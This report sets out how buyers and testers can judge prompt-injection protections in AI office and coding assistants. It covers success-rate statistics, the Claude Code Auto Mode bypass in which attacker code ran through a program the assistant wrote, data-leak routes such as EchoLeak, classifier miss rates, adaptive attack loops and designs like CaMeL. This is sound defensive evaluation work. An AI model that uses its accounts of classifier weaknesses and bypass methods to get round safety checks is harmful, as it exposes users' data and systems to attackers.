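Microsoft's classifier was the weakest of these defences. In a later replay of the first-phase emails that had triggered the mail tool, the first-phase version of the classifier caught only 60%, while the LLM judge caught 99.4%. Abdelnabi and colleagues explain that ordinary work email is full of instructions, so a classifier given only the text has difficulty distinguishing them from attacks. Copilot has other layers, and Microsoft has probably improved the classifier since 2025. But the statement that Copilot ignores instructions "once it has detected them" depends on detection, and the replay gives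 buyers some idea of how many attacks a classifier like this can miss.

Combining the defences helped a great deal. In the second phase, nobody beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini. But that phase was shorter, drew fewer teams and improved several defences at once, so it is unclear which change made the difference. A result of zero successful attacks is also harder to interpret than it looks.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

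The 0% and 80% results are both for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Neither test involved company mail, but the results show how much honest measurements of the same product can differ.

Claude Code used to need the user's approval before running most commands. Auto Mode replaces those approvals with a classifier that checks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. An attack counted as successful if, outside the test, it would have led to an irreversible and potentially harmful action, such as sending out sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode. The attack success rate was also 0.00% for two other Claude models, and 5.83% for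 GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's competing tool Codex with its automatic review switched on.

Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not tune its product to them. However, the attacks were adaptive only against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. They were optimised against that model and then used unchanged on every model in the published results, so those results cover only static attacks.

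Johann Rehberger, who had earlier reported the image leak in Copilot, tested whether the zero success rate would hold against an attack aimed at this particular product. He reported on 26 August, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (published as wunderwuzzi, 2026), that a request to summarise a web page could end with an attacker's code running on the user's computer. Claude correctly refused to run a program that the website supplied, but the attacker's code then ran through a program Claude had written itself, and Auto Mode's classifier did not block it. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts behind Rehberger's "60-80%": three successes in five runs for one version of the attack, and three in five and four in five for two configurations of another.

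Both figures can be true because they measure different things: Trajectory Labs measured the average success rate of a fixed collection of attacks, while Rehberger measured the success rate of one attack after he had designed it to get through. His attack was not in the collection. If it had been the 73rd scenario and had worked in seven of its ten runs, Anthropic would have published a rate of 7 in 730, just under 1%, even though a known attack succeeds against the product most of the time.

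Rehberger's attack succeeded in three of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He also chose the attack because it worked, so the percentage doesn't measure how many attack ideas fail. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he calls the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". The exact percentage hardly matters to a buyer, since a single success would have refuted a claim that such attacks cannot work.

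There is also a dispute about whether Rehberger's attack should count toward an injection rate. Willison (2026) first called it a prompt injection, but then accepted a reader's objection that Claude never follows malicious instructions from the website. He now calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the files around the assistant make a reasonable action harmful. A tester who counted only cases where the assistant obeyed malicious instructions would record no success, even though the attacker's code had run. Testers can avoid this dispute by defining success by the outcome, such as whether code ran or data left the system.

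Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. In his paraphrase, the company described Auto Mode as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Crosley finds that answer honest but thinks nobody should have marketed the 0.00% result as a property of the product. Anthropic did write in its post that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk", and it described the test as a measurement of the underlying model.

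### What the zero can rule out

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still have a small success rate. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*.

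Trajectory Labs tried 72 different attacks, ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, the bound would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario may well all end the same way. If they always do, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. The published zero is therefore compatible with an average success rate of up to 4% on attacks of the same kind.

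Even a low success rate matters when attackers can try many times. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. An attacker could make that many attempts by emailing each employee of a 5,000-person company once.

In practice those emails would not be independent. If all 5,000 contain the same text and reach the same version of the same assistant, they may nearly all fail or nearly all succeed. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every attack works once in a thousand tries, or that one attack in a thousand works every time. The second case is much worse, because the attacker can search for that one attack in her own account, where failures don't matter, and then send it to the target.

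For this reason neither 0.4% nor 4% limits what a determined attacker can achieve. Both are bounds on an average, and they hold only for attacks drawn from the same source as the ones tested. An attacker looks for the best attack she can find, using each failure to choose the next attempt, rather than drawing at random from Trajectory Labs' collection. More runs of the same 72 scenarios would make the average more precise but wouldn't measure how good the best attack is.

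The same problem affects the comparison with Codex. A rate of 5.83% is 42 successes in 720 attempts. Each scenario was run ten times, so the successes could come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, or from as few as five that worked almost every time. Anthropic splits the rate by type of task, but a count for each scenario would be more useful to a buyer. If only five scenarios were involved, the evidence that Claude Code is safer would be weaker than a 42-to-0 result makes it look. If the two products were equally vulnerable, a five-to-nothing split in one direction or the other would happen by chance about one time in sixteen.

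### Attacks that change with the defence

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks. It is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but it leaves out the searching a real attacker would do. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, searched for attacks that would beat 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the team got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

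Their method is a loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best ones to produce the next round. A program can do this by trial and error, with a language model suggesting changes, or by reinforcement learning, in which the attacking model learns from its scores. People can do it too, and the team ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

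One of the 12 defences was Spotlighting, the technique Microsoft uses to mark untrusted text. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, much as Google's reminders steer Gemini back to the user's task. Success rates against these defences were as low as 1% with a standard list of attacks, but rose above 95% for both with the adaptive search. Human participants also found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

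The standard list in that experiment came from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks while reading data that contains planted instructions. It gave researchers a common way to compare defences when few existed, but it is now too easy to show much about how well a defence works. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite attack success rates of at most 0.2% for GPT-5 on similar benchmarks. When they replayed emails from their contest without adapting them to GPT-5, the model made the unauthorised tool call 22.8% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained specifically to resist injection, the success rate was under 5% on older benchmarks and 32% with the replayed emails.

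Those replays ran without detectors, and any unauthorised tool call counted as a success, so the rates are not comparable with the contest's 0.8%. They do show that a model can do very well on a familiar test and much worse on attacks written by people who were trying hard. The contest emails still had some use as a starting point in 2026, when Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked. Without any revision, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2, and an attacker needs only one to succeed.

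Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone and assumed the attacker had almost unlimited computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much work that would take. A vendor could fairly object that real products combine several defences, and that it may notice an account sending thousands of odd requests. The contest results support part of this objection, since stacking defences cut the share of successful teams from 60% for the classifier alone to 17%. A defence that raises the attacker's work from 55 attempts to 535 is also worth having for a buyer. But a vendor who relies on this argument should publish how much work an attack takes, which a success rate from a static test doesn't show.

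Nicholas Carlini, second author of *The Attacker Moves Second*, is also credited as a contributor to Anthropic's Auto Mode post, so the case for adaptive testing was known inside Anthropic. Anthropic says the tests it commissioned included attacks hidden from its own developers, a safeguard most published tests lack. But the evaluation that produced the zero success rate did not let the attacker adapt to the product on sale.

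### The model and the product

Many published rates describe a model connected to a few test tools. An office suite adds search, permissions, link filters, a browser and approval prompts, and any of these can make the product safer or less safe than its model.

Trajectory Labs tested released versions of Claude Code and Codex, which is closer to a product test than most. But it gave both the same browser connection, which it had built, and did not test the protections in either company's browser extension. Using the same connection made the comparison fairer but less like what customers use. Anthropic recommends reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model.

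According to the post, attacks on Anthropic's latest models also succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with Auto Mode off and no approval prompts. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because the models resisted almost every attack without Auto Mode's classifier, the test provides almost no evidence about the classifier, although Anthropic presented the result as one for Auto Mode. The test is reasonable evidence that the new Claude models resist attacks that Trajectory Labs had optimised against Opus 4.7.

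Anthropic's other tests do examine the classifier, and they show higher failure rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of them after improvements. In a separate study, the classifier let through 11% of a set of clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Auto Mode, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 17% for real traffic, and found a significantly higher miss rate on tasks where it was unclear how far the user's permission extended. Anthropic's published 0% counts completed attacks on the model and classifier together, while its 7%, 11% and 17% figures count actions that the classifier alone should have stopped.

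Attacks can succeed much more often in tests of shipped products than in tests of models alone. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, summarises a July study by Singh, Yang and Chen, who gave malicious bug reports to Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code. About 66.5% of the reports got past every guardrail. All the rejections came from the models, and none from the protections that the products had added around them. The rate is probably high partly because a coding assistant is supposed to act on bug reports. The attacker's text is the task, so instructing the assistant to stick to its task does not help.

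Some flaws lie outside the model. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes what Elad Meged of Novee Security found when he attacked the automated coding workflows of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In Anthropic's case, one part of the program approved a command because it looked safe and another published the output by default, which leaked secrets. In Google's, the program failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set. A better model would not have fixed either flaw. Meged adds that he learned from each of Anthropic's patches where to look next, which is the adaptive loop again, with the vendor's fixes as the feedback.

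EchoLeak and ReLeak have the same structure. A test that checks whether a model obeys a hidden instruction cannot show that Teams or Bing will forward the data afterwards. A test can also overstate the risk. The mail contest counted an email as sent when the model called the tool, but Microsoft says that Copilot needs a user to start or approve any such action. If that is true, some attacks that won the contest would fail in Copilot.

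Rates don't transfer well between products from the same vendor either. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Auto Mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, and noted that its published data applied only to Claude Code. A company that connects Claude to its mail can't assume that a rate measured in a coding tool applies there, because injected text can enter through different channels and Claude can take different actions.

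### Where these rates are useful

An attack success rate is most useful for comparisons made under the same conditions. In its work for Anthropic, for example, Apollo found attacks that got past the classifier and shared some of them. Anthropic made changes, and Apollo tested again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Neither rate measures how often a real attack would succeed, but comparing them shows that the changes helped, even against unfamiliar attacks. The newly missed attacks are a regression that Anthropic could not have found from the overall rate alone.

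Comparing two protections can also correct intuitions about how well they work. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an employee would, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Still, a gap this large should worry anyone who relies on confirmation prompts, which Microsoft and Google both count among their protections. Willison (2026) accepts that Auto Mode beats constant approval requests but asks for more independent confirmation of the result on prompt injection.

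The most practical use for an office suite would be to repeat a fixed set of attacks after every update. Microsoft and Google change their assistants on their own servers, and customers usually can't stay on an old version. If an attack that failed in March succeeds in April, something has got worse, and the tester knows this without estimating how many attacks exist.

Such comparisons are sound only if the tester keeps the rest of the set-up the same, including the tasks, settings, number of attempts and definition of success, and records the version of everything. *CodeIPI*, a small test for coding agents, does this well. Its report gives the version and date of the test, the tools the agent had, and whether a defensive prompt was switched on. The test has 10 harmless samples as well as 35 with injections. Harmless samples matter because an assistant that treated every email as an attack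 would block every attack but be useless. In the mail contest, the organisers set each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails, which could still mean several false alarms a day in a busy mailbox.

The difference between two rates also has to be large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's rates of 0.09% without Auto Mode and 0.00% with it differ by about two successes in a couple of thousand attempts, which could easily be chance. In a test with 35 attacks, one more success raises the rate by almost three percentage points. Readers can judge such differences for themselves if the tester reports the number of successes for each attack, and not just a percentage.

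Finally, the tester has to keep some attacks secret and add new ones. Vendors train on published attacks, so a falling success rate on an old list may show only that the vendor trained on that list. Attackers also change their methods. In the mail contest, the updated version of Microsoft's classifier caught 68% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the mail tool, but 49% of those from the second phase, when participants could no longer reuse the earlier emails.

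## What evidence would be enough to judge one product?

A buyer can't test the claim "protected against prompt injection", because almost any result is compatible with it. A testable claim names an entry channel, a harm and any exceptions, for example "no inbound email can cause mailbox content to reach an outside server without the user's approval." One counterexample refutes that claim, but failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A buyer therefore has to decide how hard, and in what ways, someone must try to refute the claim before it is reasonable to rely on it.

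"Inbound email" should include a stranger's message that a colleague has forwarded. "Approval" should mean that the user saw what would be sent, and to whom, and agreed to it. Clicking a link that secretly carries data does not count as approval, and approving a draft may not either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that an injection can hide data in an outgoing email as non-printing characters, which even a careful user would miss.

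Each harm, including the less obvious ones, needs its own claim. In their case study of a mail and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker might want to hide messages, for instance by moving them to a folder the user rarely opens.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, defines two rules that would make good claims. Under "permitted flow", an assistant may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may receive a summary of both. Under "trusted action", an assistant may take a consequential action only if the model's context contained no untrusted text when it decided to act. A tester can detect a breach of permitted flow from outside by checking who received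 what. A breach of trusted action is harder to detect because the tester has to know what was in the model's context.

### Setting up the test

The tester should first write down what the attacker can do. A realistic attacker has no account at the target company, but can send its employees mail, attachments and invitations, and can publish web pages. She can probably also buy her own subscription to the same product and practise attacks on it. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defences work, since a result that depends on the attacker not knowing this no longer holds once she finds out.

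The tester then needs a test tenant, a separate customer account for the real product, filled with invented data. The tenant should resemble a working company, because in a nearly empty mailbox the assistant will retrieve the attacker's email every time, which makes the attack look easier than it is. To cover different permissions, it should include an executive with broad access, a junior employee with little, and a shared mailbox. The tester should try both the default settings and the buyer's own, because some protections are off by default.

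The tester plants canary data in the tenant, putting a different invented secret in each mailbox, file and calendar entry so that she can trace any leak to its source. She then monitors the servers she controls for these secrets, and continues after the conversation ends to catch delayed leaks like ReLeak's.

A tester should search for encoded, reversed and partial versions of each canary as well as the original text. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) set an automated attacker on a chatbot that had three secrets in its system prompt. They report that one defence, an output filter that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But their scoring counted a leak only if the response repeated a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of words from the prompt exactly, so the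 filter blocked the same responses that the scoring could recognise. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the response could have passed the filter and still been scored as safe.

With canaries, testers also don't need a language model to judge whether an attack worked. Nasr and colleagues found such automatic graders unreliable, because an attack can fool the grader as well as the target, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. For a falsified report, ordinary code can compare the figures in the assistant's draft with those in the source files.

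### Known attacks, then adaptive ones

Testing should start with known attacks, because they take little effort to run and a product that fails one doesn't meet its claim of protection. The tests should cover false data planted for an agent to act on, as well as hidden commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such false-data attacks and reports serious vulnerabilities to them in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, among others.

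The list should also include emails that make false claims about what the assistant may do. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. In one pair, the first email says that company policy has pre-authorised the reader's email assistant to send acknowledgements, and the second says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two injection classifiers from Meta could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

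Next, the product needs to be tested against adaptive attacks with a stated budget. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests of a mail assistant, static attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, but a program that kept revising its false claims about the situation succeeded 96.7% of the time.

The number of attempts an attacker gets can decide the result of a test. Deep and colleagues gave their attacker ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, all five defences that relied on a model had leaked something, but none had leaked everything. With up to 500 rounds, all five suffered a critical leak, the weakest in round 39 and the strongest in round 277. The breakthroughs came suddenly, after long stretches in which almost nothing worked. A test that stopped at round 250 would have found only minor leaks in the strongest defence.

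For mail, the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues is a rough guide to how many attempts a test should allow. Successful teams needed about 500 attempts on average to get past the LLM judge, but the spread was so wide that some must have needed well over a thousand. The average also excludes teams that never succeeded. A budget of 500 attempts per claim is therefore modest.

Some of the budget should pay for human testers. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while their human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

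### One layer at a time

A test of the whole product shows whether an attack gets through, but not which layer stopped the attacks that failed. A buyer needs to know this because one layer may require a licence she doesn't have, or the vendor may change it next month. The tester should run the same attacks against each layer alone, all the layers together, and all but one of them.

Deep and colleagues did all of this. With every defence switched on, nothing leaked. When they removed the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was too low to include any of the three secrets. Each of the remaining layers had broken on its own in fewer than 3,000 attacks, yet together they kept the secrets through 5,000. Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but their results for combined layers are more encouraging than that conclusion.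 However, they ran the experiment only once, and the combination included some hard-coded rules on input.

Customers can't switch off most layers of a commercial office suite, so this step needs the vendor's cooperation.

### Assuming the model already obeys

Deterministic controls can be tested more directly, by assuming the model has already been deceived and checking what happens next. In an advisory on testing AI systems, the security publication SC Media recommends simulating a model that cooperates with a forbidden request, then confirming that the surrounding system blocks it. If the model refuses the request instead, the tester doesn't learn whether the system would have blocked it.

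In the simplest version, the tester acts as the victim and types the attacker's request herself. She asks the assistant to show an image from her own server with a canary in its address, then repeats the request with every notation for images and links and every approved address that might forward a request. If the canary reaches her server, data can leave by that route. This test would have exposed the gap in Copilot's link filter that Aim Labs used in EchoLeak, without anyone writing an email that could fool a classifier. SC Media suggests the same approach for retrieval, using queries for documents outside the user's permissions.

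Typing the request doesn't always test the control, because the model may refuse. Some controls also depend on who made the request. Microsoft says that a user must start or approve any email Copilot sends, and a typed request arguably counts as starting one. In both cases, the clean solution is for the vendor to replace the model's output with a scripted tool call, so that only the control is tested.

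Some exit channels have to stay open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a sandbox that permits outgoing mail, where an injected prompt can still make the assistant send secrets in a plausible email. For such a channel, the tester checks the rule on recipients, or checks whether the approval step always appears and shows the user the real recipient and the complete content.

Direct testing covers only the exit channels on the tester's list. A tester focused on browsers would not have listed the background file processing that ReLeak used.

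### Blocked work and later changes

The tester also has to measure how much legitimate work the protections block, which can vary widely between defences that let the same share of attacks succeed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly written attacks. The DeBERTa classifier and PromptArmor each let 7.5% of attacks succeed, but agents completed 40% of their tasks with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor.

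The legitimate tasks should include emails that the assistant ought to act on, because a defence can do well on a standard benchmark and still make the assistant worse at doing what the user asked. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave models the same emails with two different user requests. One asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have replied, and the other asked it to confirm receipt, so it should have. When asked only for a summary, Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injection, replied to 88% of the emails containing false claims of authority, compared with 54% for the model it was built from.

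Requests for approval also burden the user. Kolluri and colleagues propose measuring both the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completes and the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each. At *k* = 0, the second measure is the share of tasks the agent completes without any approvals. As *k* rises, a buyer can see how many more tasks the agent completes with each extra approval allowed per task.

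All of these results go out of date. SC Media advises retesting whenever the model, data sources or tools change, not only when a company first deploys a system. A new protection is also a reason to retest. For example, Office 365 for IT Pros describes a Defender filter that changes which emails reach Copilot, so results from before July 2026 may overstate the risk for customers who have the filter. The tester should also repeat a small, fixed set of attacks on a schedule to catch changes that the vendor doesn't announce.

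### A worked plan

Suppose a tester wants to cover six entry channels: email text, email attachments, shared files, calendar invitations, web pages, and links that carry a prompt. She considers four harms: data leaves the company, the assistant acts without approval, it produces a false answer or document, or it stores a planted memory. That makes 24 combinations of channel and harm.

If she tries 30 independent scenarios for one combination and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 10%, by the 3/*n* rule. Testing all 24 combinations this way takes 720 scenarios. Even then, she should expect at least one combination to look safer than it is by chance. If every combination had a true success rate of 10%, each would have a 4% chance of showing no successes in 30 attempts (0.9³⁰), so on average one of the 24 would show none.

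Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 scenarios per combination, or 7,200 in all. If a tester needed half an hour to devise, plant and check each new scenario (an illustrative figure), the 10% plan would take 360 hours, or nine working weeks, and the 1% plan would take 3,600 hours, or about two years for one person. A language model can write scenarios much faster, but near-copies of the same attack don't count as independent. When Abdelnabi and colleagues grouped the 208,095 different texts from their contest by similarity, more than half fell into 198 clusters.

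These figures don't include adaptive attacks, which add 12,000 attempts at 500 per combination. If each attempt takes a program two minutes, all 12,000 take 400 hours, or 40 hours on ten test accounts at once.

Testers can avoid much of this work by testing the exit channels directly, because stolen data must leave through one of them, whichever of the six entry channels the attack used. A tester could list five exit channels (images, links, outgoing messages, created files, and code with network access) and try 20 variants of each. Those 100 checks can replace the 1,800 data-theft scenarios in the 1% plan. A further 50 checks, this time of the approval step, can replace the 1,800 scenarios for unapproved actions by covering ten kinds of action in five variants each.

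| Harm | Scenarios for a 1% bound | With direct tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaves the company | 1,800 | 100 checks |
| Assistant acts without approval | 1,800 | 50 checks |
| False answer or document | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Planted memory | 1,800 | 1,800, or a few checks if saving a memory needs approval |
| Total | 7,200 | 3,750 or fewer |

A buyer who accepts a 10% bound for the last two harms needs 360 scenarios for them plus the 150 checks. At half an hour each, that takes 255 hours, which is less than the original 10% plan. The evidence on theft and unapproved actions is also much better, because it no longer depends on whether the tester thought of the right wording for an email.

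A deterministic rule always gives the same result for the same input, so one run per variant is usually enough. Race conditions like the one in SearchLeak are an exception, so the tester should repeat checks on anything that appears piece by piece. If she finds an open exit channel, she can use the adaptive budget on the entry channels that might lead to it.

Direct tests don't help with false answers, because showing the user an answer is what the product is for.

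### Layered defences or limits by design

Security researchers disagree about what evidence should convince a buyer. Some would rely on many layers of protection and repeated attempts to break them, and Microsoft describes its own defence as multi-layered. Others say a buyer should trust only a design that limits what the model can do after a prompt injection succeeds.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's models can offer reliable guarantees, since image classifiers are still vulnerable to deliberately misleading inputs after more than a decade of research. They propose designing agents so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action.

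The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on it, explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss.

1. A privileged model, which sees only her request, writes a short program: read the calendar, format the entries, email the result to the boss.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs a model to process untrusted text, such as the calendar entries, it calls a quarantined model that cannot use any tools.
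3. The interpreter stores the result in a variable, with labels recording where the data came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the content.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy.

An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation can't add a step or change the recipient, because the program existed before any model read the invitation. The instruction can still change the text of the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the altered text could carry a new injection to the boss's assistant.

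Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler rule, inspired by Willison's three conditions for data theft (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out). Meta widens the last condition to include any change the agent can make. Under Meta's rule, until someone can reliably detect injections, an agent that meets all three conditions in one session should act only under supervision, such as human approval. An assistant that reads strangers' mail could then send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Restricting mail to trusted recipients is a weak safeguard against some harms because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, an attacker may want the assistant to write to a coworker, for instance to ask her to ignore a security alert.

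The strongest argument on the other side is that office work depends on text from other people. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If that is true, the assistant should help, and if it is false, the email is an attack. The assistant can't tell which from the email alone. A design that ignores the claim will block some honest requests, and one that accepts it will let some attacks through. They call this an informal impossibility argument and apply it to classifiers and model training too, so it doesn't show that layers are better. It rules out a perfect rule, but a design could still block the dangerous cases and ask a person about the doubtful ones.

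Estimates of how much design limits reduce usefulness vary widely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness on the AgentDojo benchmark as comparatively modest. Kolluri and colleagues found that defences of this type reduce completed tasks by up to 30%. In *The Devil is in the Context*, agents with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of their tasks. CaMeL also had the lowest attack success rate in that study, 2.5%, against 17.5% with no defence. Judging from the percentages, the study seems to have used about 40 attacks. If so, CaMeL let through one and PromptArmor, another defence, let through three, which is too small a difference to choose between them.

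Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the secure designs. Researchers usually count only the tasks that a secure agent completes without human approval, but they let the undefended agent act freely, whereas a real product would make it stop to ask permission. A basic version of the team's approach needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals with no loss in completed tasks, and an agent that knew the rules and planned around them did better still. Such an agent can ask the user once to vouch for an email containing a ten-item to-do list, instead of asking ten times. The argument is good, but the team was measuring its own design and assumed in its experiments that the human would approve.

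That work builds on FIDES, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES tracks labels much as CaMeL does, but it lets the main model read untrusted text and then limits the model's actions more tightly. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature for developers who build their own agents. The announcement makes no claim about Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also lists limitations that matter to a tester. If a developer forgets to label a data source, FIDES treats its content as trusted and public. Once an untrusted item enters the conversation, everything after it counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the item. In a mail assistant, untrusted items would enter almost at once.

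A design's security guarantee holds in a product only if the implementation preserves it. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and a permission system called Progent on agents running five different models. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks compared with no defence, and Progent cut useful work by about two thirds or more on three of the four models where the researchers measured it. The only added defence that helped was a change to the model. The researchers limit their findings on CaMeL and Progent to their own adaptations, which worked at the level of the command shell. The results don't refute CaMeL, but a vendor's statement that a product "uses a CaMeL-style design" proves little until someone has tested that product.

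Each side still lacks evidence about office suites. Supporters of layered defence need a published adaptive test of a complete product, run with a stated budget and repeated over several versions. Those who favour design limits need confirmation that a real suite labels every source and checks every tool call, and figures on how much ordinary office work gets done under those rules.

The case for design limits is stronger for data theft and unapproved actions, because a tester can check a fixed list of rules far more thoroughly than a model's behaviour. Design limits do much less to prevent false summaries and falsified reports. An attacker can still make CaMeL's quarantined model misreport the content it processes, and Meta states that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers. A buyer concerned about these attacks depends on layered defences and adversarial testing. Microsoft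 advises developers to combine probabilistic and deterministic defences, so a buyer can reasonably ask for evidence on both.

### From weakest to strongest

The table ranks evidence that a protection works. One confirmed attack outranks all of it, because it is enough to refute a claim of protection for the version attacked.

| Evidence | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|
| The vendor lists its protection layers | The vendor says these layers exist. How well they work is unknown. |
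| Low success rate for a model on a public list of attacks | The model resists those attacks, perhaps because its developer trained it on them. |
| Low success rate for the shipped product on attacks hidden from the vendor | On average, attacks of that kind rarely work on that version. A determined attacker may still get through. |
| No success by adaptive attackers with a stated budget against the shipped product | Breaking the claim probably takes more effort than the testers spent, or a method they didn't try. |
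| Exit channels and approval steps hold in direct tests | The tested routes were closed in that version, even to a fully deceived model. Untested routes may be open. |
| A design that limits a deceived model, with an independent check of the implementation, direct tests, and retests after changes | The buyer can rely on the specific claims that the design covers, while the checked configuration stays in place. |

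Evidence from the lower rows doesn't replace adaptive testing for harms that the design leaves open.

### What a test report should contain

A reader should be able to work out from the report which row of the table applies. SC Media criticises reports that list vulnerabilities by type of attack, because an auditor can't tell from them which controls anyone tested. It recommends organising the results by control, with the test cases and the evidence for each. At a minimum, a report should contain:

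- The claims tested, in full, with definitions of success and approval.
- The product, the version and the dates. Where the vendor shows no version number, the report should give the time of each run and the name of the model, if the product displays it.
- The settings, including licences, administrator rules, user permissions, connected data sources, and any layers switched off for the test.
- The attacker's assumed powers and the attack budget, in attempts and in hours of human work, including how far the testers could adapt.
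- The results for each scenario, with the number of runs and successes, every successful attack even if the vendor has since fixed it, and the legitimate work that the protections blocked.
- The limits, such as entry and exit channels that nobody tested and layers that the testers couldn't isolate.
- Who paid for the test, who chose the attacks, whether the vendor could veto publication, and what the testers sell. Deep and colleagues work largely for Swept AI, and their paper recommends verifying defences with "tools like Swept AI".

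## Who can do the testing, and what access and permission do they need?

Anyone who buys a Microsoft 365 Copilot subscription can attack the assistant in a test tenant, and Microsoft's rules encourage this. Google's terms forbid Workspace customers from looking for vulnerabilities unless their contract expressly allows it. In both suites, customers can't switch off most protection layers, and they often can't see which layer stopped an attack. Researchers at companies that sell security products found most of the known flaws, and they choose their own targets. Nobody appears to have published a test that runs the same attacks against two complete office suites.

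### Three levels of access

A tester with an ordinary account has the same access an attacker could buy. She needs a mailbox in the suite, an outside mailbox to send from, and a server to receive canary data. Outsiders found all the Copilot flaws described earlier, apparently without special access from Microsoft.

An ordinary account is much less useful for interpreting an attack that fails. If nothing leaks, the classifier may have caught the email, the model may have ignored it, or Copilot may never have retrieved it. In the last case, the attack didn't test the protection, but a tester who can't tell which of these happened will count the failed attack in the product's favour. Abdelnabi and colleagues avoided this problem in their mail contest by telling participants which steps of each attack had succeeded.

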